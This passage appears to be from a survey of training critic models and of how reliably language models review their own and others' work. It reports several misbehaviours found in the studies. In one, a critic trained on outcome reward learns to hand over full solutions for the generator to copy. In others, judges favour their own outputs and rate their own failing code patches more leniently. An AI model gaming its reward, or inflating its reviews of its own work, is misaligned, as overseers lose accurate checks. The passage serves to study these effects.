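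The critic could also help a generator stronger than itself, at least on these problems. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of them alone, 23.03% after one critique from the trained critic and 25.45% after five. With its own critiques, it solved 20.97% after one round and 20.61% after five. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than two critics without this training did. It raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 33.39%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 34.82% and those of the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder to 35.36%.

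### Good revisions and bad verdicts

CTRL's reinforcement learning made the critic's advice much better but barely improved its verdicts. The critic's macro F1, a combined measure of how well it recognised passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during the imitation stage, when it learned from real test results, and then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning.

This is because the reward depends only on whether the revised answer is correct. A critic that wrongly objects to a correct answer still gets the full reward if the generator ignores the objection. If it finds a real error that the generator can't fix, it gets nothing, just as it would for approving the answer.

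*Critique-RL* tested this kind of training on school mathematics problems, with a generator and a critic that both started from the small model Qwen2.5-3B but were trained separately. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious. It seldom caused a right answer to be changed to a wrong one, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers. Another reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one right. This made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but did little to stop right ones from being changed to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

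The remedy in *Critique-RL* is to train the verdict first. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, and the revision plays no part. In Stage II, the reward is

(1 if the revision is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict was right),

with a penalty for drifting far from the Stage I critic. A right verdict followed by a failed revision now earns 0.2 instead of nothing, and a wrong verdict followed by a successful revision earns 1 instead of the full 1.2.

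These are the results on the competition problems in MATH, again with Qwen2.5-3B as the base for both models:

| Training of the critic | Right answers after revision | Right verdicts on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's method, reward for the revision | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage I only, reward for the verdict | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage II only, reward for both | 47.6% | 79.7% |
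| Stage I, then Stage II | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The generator gets 63.1% of these problems wrong on its first attempt, so a critic that called every answer wrong would give the right verdict 63.1% of the time. The critic trained on revisions alone is not much better, at 69.3%. Including the verdict in the reward in either stage produces most of the improvement, and including it in both adds another three or four points.

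Revision-only and verdict-only training led to almost the same share of correct final answers. Someone who uses a critic only to prompt revisions might therefore not notice how poor its verdicts are, but they would notice if they used it as a gate, because a gate depends entirely on the verdict.

### Writing and research reports, where no test decides

A short story has no answer key, so another model has to score the revision. A higher score doesn't prove that the critique helped, because a capable generator may improve its draft on a second attempt whatever the critique says. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this effect on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored here out of 100. Their generator, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, improved its drafts by 0.97 points when it tried again without a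 critique, by 1.01 when it received the same general advice for every text, and by 0.55 when it received a critique written for a different text. With critiques of the right text from their trained critic, it improved them by 2.78 points, so about a third of that improvement would have happened without any critique.

TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a reward proposed in August 2026, is meant to credit the critique only for what it caused. A judge model reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision together and gives four diagnostic scores. They rate whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether critique and revision both stayed faithful to the original instruction. The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward.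 The diagnostic scores come first so that the judge has to consider each question before it decides on the final score.

The critic also starts from Qwen3-8B, and the two models train in turn. In each of three rounds, the critic first trains on 2,000 prompts with the current generator. The generator then revises drafts with the new critic's help, and a judge that can't see the critiques picks out the revisions that are better than their drafts. The generator trains on 2,000 of these draft-revision pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the revision more likely and the draft less likely. It learns to write first drafts that resemble its revisions, and the next round's critic has to find what is still wrong with them.

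Over the three rounds, the generator's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 76.72. The score is for unaided drafts, so it measures what the generator learned from the critic, not what the critic would add as a reviewer. Most of the rise doesn't depend on TAISCORE, since the generator reached 75.41 when it trained on revisions prompted by an untrained critic, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. It reached 75.96 with a TAISCORE critic that was trained once and then kept fixed, and alternating between training the critic and the generator added the last 0.76 points.

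The difference was clearer in human judgments than on the benchmark. Three students compared texts for 50 of the prompts without knowing which system had written them. The majority preferred the generator trained in turn with its critic on 36 prompts and the one with the unchanging critic on 5. On research reports, the share of reference key points that the generator covered rose from 71.9% to 76.1%, while the share it contradicted stayed at about 1%.

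All of this training uses scores from one judge, gpt-oss-120B. To check those scores, Kim and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, using the same instructions. The two judges shared a top-scoring revision for 89.5% of the prompts, though this measure is lenient because several revisions could tie for the top score. When both judges scored one of two revisions higher, they agreed on which was better in 77.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the other 22.1%, training on Claude's scores would have pushed the critic in the opposite direction.

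This check used plain Qwen3-8B as both critic and generator, before any of this training. It therefore can't show whether the judges would still agree about a critic trained on thousands of prompts to fit gpt-oss-120B's judgments. The same concern applies to generators trained to score well with a critic, which a later section covers. The students' preferences are better evidence on this point, though there were only three students.

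### Is a second model worth its cost?

A separate critic needs its own training and adds computation with every use. An alternative is to put that effort into the generator. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues tried both in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (October 2026). Their generator was an agent that answered questions by searching passages and combining facts from several of them. The critic advised the agent up to three times per question while it worked, and earned a reward if the final answer was right. The agent and critic started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

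| | No critic | Critic trained with the original generator | Critic trained with the improved generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 21.6% | 46.9% | – |
| Generator after its own training | 49.7% | 51.7% | 63.6% |

Training the generator directly worked slightly better than adding a critic, 49.7% against 46.9%, but the standard errors are almost three points each, so the two are close to a tie. Direct training also leaves only one model to run. But its progress had levelled off by then, and a critic trained with the improved generator added another 13.9 points. The earlier critic added only 2.0, which suggests that a critic becomes less helpful as its generator improves. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a critic trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model helped their Qwen3-8B generator less than one trained for Qwen3-8B itself.

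Many developers offer their models only as a service, so not everyone can train the generator. A critic trained with a small open model can still help these larger models. The 4-billion-parameter critic raised the score of Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, from 38.6% to 51.0% on the same questions. When Kimi K3 acted as its own critic without training for the role, its score fell to 30.2%. The trained critic helped less when Wikipedia searches replaced the supplied passages, and its benefit was less than a point for two of the three larger models.

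Extra computation could explain some of a critic's benefit, because drafting, reviewing and revising takes more of it than answering once. *Critique-RL* tested this on MATH and found that running the whole cycle a given number of times used computation more efficiently than a majority vote over three times as many unrevised answers. It didn't compare the critic with further training of the generator.

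A critic rewarded for results may also start solving problems itself instead of critiquing. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, it began within a few hundred training steps to write out solutions for the generator to copy. The reward encourages this because, if the generator reliably copies what it receives, a correct solution always earns full reward, whereas a hint leaves the generator some chance of failure. The user then has a second solver whose work nobody checks. Supplying a full solution is harder on tasks that require searches or other actions, since the critic doesn't have all the information it needs to complete them.

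*CriticGen* has one model both review an answer and rewrite it, while a separately trained model writes the criteria. It was trained on examples written by GPT-5, with no reward for the revision. The *CriticGen* model built on Qwen2.5-7B improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Without this training, the same base model improved 69.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model improved 73.8%. GPT-5 also judged these results, comparing the old and new answers on one criterion at a time, so an edit that helped clarity but harmed accuracy could count as an improvement.

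The written critique is useful even when the same model does the rewriting. In a slightly smaller version of *CriticGen*, the share of improved answers fell from 73.5% to 62.4% when the developers trained the model to rewrite without first writing a score, reason and suggestion. Leaving out only the reason or only the suggestion lowered the share by at least as much, which is odd if each part contributes separately. The paper doesn't compare the model with a separate critic and reviser of the same total size, so it doesn't show whether one model or two is better.

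Training a model to critique may also make it a better generator. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding model partly on writing programs and partly on judging them. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points above one trained only to write programs. Training only on judging gave worse results than training only on writing. A team that can afford only one model could still include critique in the model's training, but the team would lose whatever independence a separate critic offers.

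### How large does a critic need to be?

Larger critics write critiques that look better but improve revisions only a little. Kim and colleagues tested this with untrained models, giving the same generator critiques of the same draft from a smaller and a larger critic. The larger critic's comments scored higher for quality in all five comparisons, but the generator followed them less closely in two, and the revisions improved by an average of only 0.09 points out of 10. Using a larger reviser with the same critique improved the revisions by about 0.39 points.

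One case shows how a better critique can be less useful. A user wanted a martial-arts story revised so that calligraphy shaped its plot and themes. The 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a few local changes, such as a former rival and a larger part for the mentor, and the generator made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, but the generator adopted only isolated pieces and never connected the rival to the climax. The larger critic's critique scored 9.0 for quality and the smaller critic's scored 8.3, but the generator scored 3.5 for following the larger critic's critique and 8.8 for following the smaller critic's.

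The average gain of 0.09 is equivalent to about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale of the other WritingBench results. That is not far below the 1.3 points by which the trained TAISCORE critic beat the untrained gpt-oss-120B when each simply guided a revision. A larger critic therefore seems to help a little, but training a small one for its generator can help as much or more.

A small critic worked less well in *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026). TraceForge generates reasoning traces in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The critic learns to tell real traces from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic had learned shortcuts that let it score well on unseen examples but gave the generator nothing to learn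 from. Wang then switched to a critic at least as large as the generator, but doesn't report the sizes or scores from the failed attempt.

This doesn't contradict the TAISCORE result. The TAISCORE critic is small compared with gpt-oss-120B, but it is the same size as its generator, as Wang recommends. The two critics also have different jobs. The TraceForge critic might be able to identify a generated trace from a phrase the generator overuses, but pointing out such a phrase wouldn't improve a story, and TAISCORE rewards its critic only for improvement. TraceForge also trains the generator on the critic's verdict, so a verdict based on superficial features teaches the generator to make only superficial changes.

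Critics smaller than their generators have worked elsewhere. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to advise coding agents every five or ten steps. Both critics learned by imitating Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller one also learned from Claude's rankings of its critiques. Neither critic's training used revisions. Six larger agents, each paired with whichever critic helped it more, solved 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. One agent also finished in fewer steps, which cut the cost per problem from $0.08 to $0.03, even with the critic included.

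The largest of these gains, GLM-4.7-Flash's rise in success rate from 21.6% to 37.6%, had little to do with finding faults. Working alone, the agent submitted a finished solution within its step limit on only 36.0% of problems. With the critic, which also reminds the agent to submit when time is short, it did so on 83.4%. The share of submitted solutions that worked fell from about 60% to 45%, presumably because the agent was now also submitting solutions to harder problems. The results with Qwen3-32B are better evidence that the critic's advice was useful, because the 8-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate from 8.8% to 13.8% even though the agent submitted less often.

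Size and training can partly substitute for each other. After imitation alone, the larger critic did better than the smaller one with all six agents, by up to 3.2 points. Once the smaller critic had also trained on the rankings, it did better than the larger one with four of the six. Claude Opus 4.6 was a far better critic than either, raising Qwen3-32B to 26.8%, but using it cost $0.28 per problem, compared with $0.05 for the agent alone.

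When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude give detailed instructions as well as general advice, Qwen3-32B reached 40.6%. They looked at 50 problems to see why. In 23 of them, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines of its solution from the critique, compared with one problem when Claude could give only general advice.

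## How well does a model review its own work?

At first, the proof generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 tended to approve its own flawed proofs. This kind of failure has three plausible explanations. The generator may lack the knowledge needed to spot the flaw. It may give higher marks to text that resembles its own, whoever wrote it. Or it may approve a proof because it has just written it in the same conversation.

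Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and experiments can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model misses the fault whoever wrote the text and wherever it appears | A reviewer that knows more, or outside information such as test results |
| Familiarity | In a fresh session without names, the model still overrates its own text, and similar text by others | A reviewer that writes differently |
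| Commitment | The model rates the same text higher in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one | A fresh session |

Almost all the evidence below comes from general-purpose models that were not trained as critics, so it shows what a team can expect if it asks such a model to check its own work.

### Correction with and without outside information

Several early papers reported that models could improve their answers by rereading them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the best-known gains depended on outside information. The experimenters had compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model got another try at every wrong answer without any chance to spoil a right one. On a multiple-choice question, even a random second guess could then turn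 a wrong answer into a right one.

Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer in the same conversation and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without the key | With the key deciding when to stop |
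|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to the GSM8K math problems, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing quarter twice and got $18, but found the right answer, $24, on review. In another, it correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75, but when asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there.

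The instruction to "find problems" may have caused some of the drop in scores, since it implies there are problems to find. When GPT-4-Turbo was told only to verify the answer and explain, its score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. But none of the three instructions the researchers compared raised the score of GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2 on either test.

Models' commitment to their own answers doesn't explain these results very well, because the models abandoned too many correct ones. They seem to have been unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to a lack of knowledge.

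Using more copies of the same model didn't solve the problem either. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers over two rounds, producing nine answers in all, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine answers reached 88.2%.

Outside information can make a model's review of its own work much more useful. In the programming experiments of the previous section, untrained Qwen2.5-Coder gained far more from critiquing its own programs when it also had the test results.

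### The same error in someone else's words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested missing knowledge more directly. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and either the user or the model then says that the answer is 3. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of arithmetic. The measure is

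blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

One model correctly answered 90.6% of very simple questions when the error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was in its own answer. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Models that do, usually called reasoning models, had little or no blind spot, and some corrected themselves slightly more often than they corrected the user.

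In this experiment, the model continues from the planted error without being asked to review anything, so the test measures whether it notices the error unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 90.2% of the errors planted in its own answers, up from 56.7% and close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

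Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, most of which show polished answers without any corrections. In the instruction datasets Tsui examined, a typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. A model that seems to be defending its answer may therefore have rarely seen an answer corrected halfway through.

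Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered the step-by-step reasoning of open models, and the models often repaired it, even those without training in long reasoning. The position of the error may matter, because a model still working through a problem has more opportunity to notice a mistake than one that has already stated its answer.

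Tests with planted errors also overstate how much it would help in practice to present a model's work to it as someone else's. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model can fail to flag an error despite having that knowledge. But it suggests that, at least for models like these, a fresh session of the same model would still miss most of the mistakes the first session left in.

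### Do models prefer their own writing?

A critic also has to score text, and a model in that role may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked this tendency to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of unlabelled summaries. In one test they asked which summary was better, and in another which was the model's own. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models tended to prefer their own.

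The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to another writer's summary when it was labelled as their own.

These judges were also unreliable in that swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel out the effect of order.

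Self-preference could also arise without a model recognising its own writing, if models favour text that is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured each text's perplexity for the judge, which is low when the judge can easily predict the text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words the model was likely to choose. Nearly all the judges favoured text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it.

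But a strong model may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, and their evidence against this objection was indirect. If two models compare their summaries purely on quality, they should pick the same winner each time, so the percentages of comparisons in which each model prefers its own summary should add up to 100%. The total was higher, so in some comparisons both models must have preferred their own.

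*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used problems with known answers and found that much of models' preference for their own answers was justified. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly because more of those answers were right. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to favour its wrong answer over a right one.

### Taking quality out of the comparison

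A model that gets a problem wrong may vote for its own answer over the right one because it can't recognise the right one, not because it prefers its own work. In that case, it would vote for another model's wrong answer too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from another model and counting only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

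For example, when Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answers on MATH-500 with another model's right ones, it gave the wrong answers an average of 54.1% of its vote. Other models' wrong answers got about 34%, so about 20 percentage points were self-preference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 28.3% and about 30%, so it showed no self-preference. The Qwen result is based on only 20 problems, because the model got few wrong.

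Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. It also reversed the result for GPT-4 in a repeat of the news-summary experiment, in which GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 gave just under half of its vote to its own inferior summaries, but about two-thirds to those of other models. Most of the apparent favouritism was therefore poor judgment on questions that the judge itself had got wrong, which again points to missing knowledge. Larger models, particularly Qwen models, often kept a clear self-preference, however.

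*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality differently, by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team answered 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two positions.

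All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers at or near the top, so its bias was only 0.97.

The evidence is weaker for the two Qwen models, whose answers the judges ranked lowest. A judge that ranks partly at random will move a weak answer towards the middle of the list, which looks like bias by this measure even if the judge treats every model's answers the same way. Random ranking can't explain the results for the models near the top, because it would push their answers down.

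Hiding the authors' names didn't reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. In the earlier result, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes followed the labels, but the newer models seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

A critic's scores can also hide its bias toward its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Terra scored all answers harshly, but was more lenient with its own. A team that looked only at the scores Terra gave its own answers would think it unusually self-critical.

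The study doesn't show whose rankings were right, because the doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers. A model might prefer its own answers because it applies the same sound medical standards when it writes and when it judges, which would make the preference consistent rather than unfair. But the result is similar for someone who wants a second opinion, because the review would not test the standards used to write the answer.

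### How much does familiarity explain?

If familiarity causes self-preference, a model should also favour text from its close relatives. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge saw its own answers. It too kept the answers the same and compared judges. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained about 7.6 percentage points from a related judge, compared with 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

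A simpler calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, would have been misleading. It gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the family preference, though the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items.

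Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, by a factor of about two per token (a word or part of a word). When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the judges' preference for that text shrank by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the preference, but the calculation can't establish a cause, because predictable text may share other features that the judges favour.

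*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that familiarity did not fully explain self-preference. It examined only the texts that each judge found most predictable, to limit variation in familiarity. Self-preference was still strong on programs, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 means none, but nearly vanished on medical answers, where the ratio was 1.03. On programs in particular, judges favoured their own outputs most when they also identified them as their own, which supports the original idea that recognition plays a part.

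### Finding faults in one's own reasoning

A critic could overrate its own text and still find the faults in it. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan et al., 2026) tests fault-finding separately, using 3,872 reasoning traces from six models answering questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Two other models first labelled every step as right or wrong, and people then checked or corrected the labels. The six models acted as critics of their own traces and of each other's.

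Four of the six models were worse at judging the steps in their own traces than in other models' traces, and two were better. The strongest critics, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, had the largest deficits on their own work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons from a false assumption may make the same assumption when it reviews.

That may be so, but the text being judged also varies in this comparison. A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, which would make them harder for every critic to judge, including critics from other developers. Settling this would require comparing different critics on the same traces, as the medical and family studies did with answers.

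### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

Commitment is easier to isolate, because the experimenter can keep the text and the reviewer the same and change only where the text appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models across a range of tasks. For code, they used software faults from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to fix. A model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely it was to be correct. The software's own tests determined whether the patch was correct.

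The model rated its patch in one of three settings. In the fresh-context setting, the patch appeared in a user's message with no sign that the model had written it. In the same-response setting, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the later-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer would score 1, while random guessing would score about 0.5.

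| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same response | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones. These figures seem to describe one example rather than an average over the ten models, and the paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 did the rating. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in every model they studied, but not in every task.

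The drop occurred only when the model had written the patch itself. When the experimenters put another model's patch in the reviewer's previous reply, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The patch's position in the conversation therefore isn't enough to cause the bias, and something about the model's own code must contribute. Familiarity and commitment may together cause the bias.

In a related test, models rated the security risk of patches. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch, or that another model had, usually changed the rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

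AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can understate the harm to a gate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a model in a fresh context rates every failing patch 6 and every passing patch 8, so the developer accepts anything rated 7 or more. If the model rates failing patches 7.5 in the original conversation and passing patches still get an 8, the AUROC is still perfect, but the gate accepts every failing patch.

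A developer may miss this bias in testing, because reviewers are commonly tested on a fixed collection of patches written by other models or by people, where the bias largely disappears. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the patch to a fresh context for review. This takes somewhat more computation, because the model has to process the code again instead of reusing the computation from the conversation in which it wrote the patch.

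## Is a different model an independent reviewer?

A fresh session removes a model's commitment to what it has just written, but not the gaps in its knowledge. The usual remedy is to have a different model review the output, in the hope that it has different gaps. How much the two models still have in common depends on how separately they were trained.

| Reviewer | What it shares with the generator |
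|---|---|
| Same session | Everything, including the conversation |
| Fresh session of the same model | All of its training |
| Separately trained critic from the same base model | The initial training, where a model learns most of its knowledge |
| Another model from the same family | Much of the training data and many of the methods |
| Model from another developer | Much of the public text that every developer uses, and sometimes examples written by the same older models |

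CriticGPT is in the third row, and Microsoft's pairing of GPT with Claude is in the last. The order is approximate, because a small model may differ more from the largest model in its family than a critic differs from its base model. The boundaries between families are also unclear, because developers build on each other's work. For example, DeepSeek has released Qwen models that it trained further on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, and those models arguably belong to both families.

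### When are errors independent?

Two models make independent errors if one is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the other does. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their separate error rates.

Suppose the generator gets 30% of questions wrong, and the critic would get 20% wrong if it had to answer them itself. In 1,000 questions, the generator makes 300 mistakes. With independent errors, the critic would also be wrong on 60 of those 300 questions, or 20%. But if the two models tend to fail on the same questions, the share is higher. Write g for the generator's error rate, c for the critic's, and ρ for the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent). Then

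P(critic wrong, given that the generator is wrong) = c + ρ √( c(1 − c)(1 − g) / g ).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.611, or about 51%. The critic would be wrong on 152 of the 300 questions that the generator got wrong.

The next table shows how this affects a gate, under the simplifying assumption that the critic gives a wrong verdict on exactly the questions it would get wrong itself.

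| Correlation | Over-acceptance rate | Over-rejection rate | Accepted accuracy | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 90.3% | 20.3 points |
| 0.25 | 35.3% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 15.1 points |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 6.9% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| 0.76 (the maximum for these error rates) | 66.7% | 0% | 77.8% | 7.8 points |

All four critics give the right verdict 80% of the time. They would look equally good in a test of accuracy alone, although the first adds more than twice as much as the last.

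The simplifying assumption is not quite true of real critics, because a critic can be wrong on a question and still catch another model's mistake. In the biography of Dorothy Hodgkin, for example, the generator dated her Nobel Prize to 1969 instead of 1964. A critic that would have answered 1962 would still object to 1969, though it would then suggest another wrong year. Conversely, a critic that would have answered 1964 if asked directly may miss the error in a fluent sentence. Correlations from question-answering tests therefore measure how often two models are wrong together, and only indirectly how often one approves the other's mistakes.

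Even models with nothing in common can make correlated errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and the generator gets 50% of them wrong and the critic 35%. On the easy half, the rates are 10% and 5%. The overall error rates are then 30% and 20%, and within each half the errors are independent. Yet the critic is wrong on 30% of the questions that the generator gets wrong, compared with 20% of all questions. Switching to another developer's model can't remove this part of the correlation unless different questions are hard for the new model.

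### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers relied on a similar assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The vote protects strongly against errors if the versions fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Even the worst version handled more than 99% of the inputs correctly. But at least two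 versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. In other cases, programmers made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Using different programmers was therefore not enough to make the failures independent, but it still helped, because on most inputs where one version failed, most of the others were right.

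Two language models may well have more in common than two students do. They have usually learned from much of the same text, and both have learned from text written by other models.

### Verification across model families

The broadest experiment with language models favours a reviewer from another family. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to science questions. Each model solved the problems and judged solutions as correct or incorrect. All were general-purpose models that had not been trained as critics, and they were prompted to act as a teacher marking a student's answer.

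The main comparison used 21 of the models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Verifier gain was largest when the reviewer came from a different family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. A strong model may therefore be a poor reviewer of its own work even if it reviews other families' work well.

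Lu and colleagues then measured similarity directly instead of relying on model family. They used a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how close two models' solutions were on average. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

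Strong models may gain so little from checking their own solutions partly because they already check them while writing, which leaves fewer errors to find afterward. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

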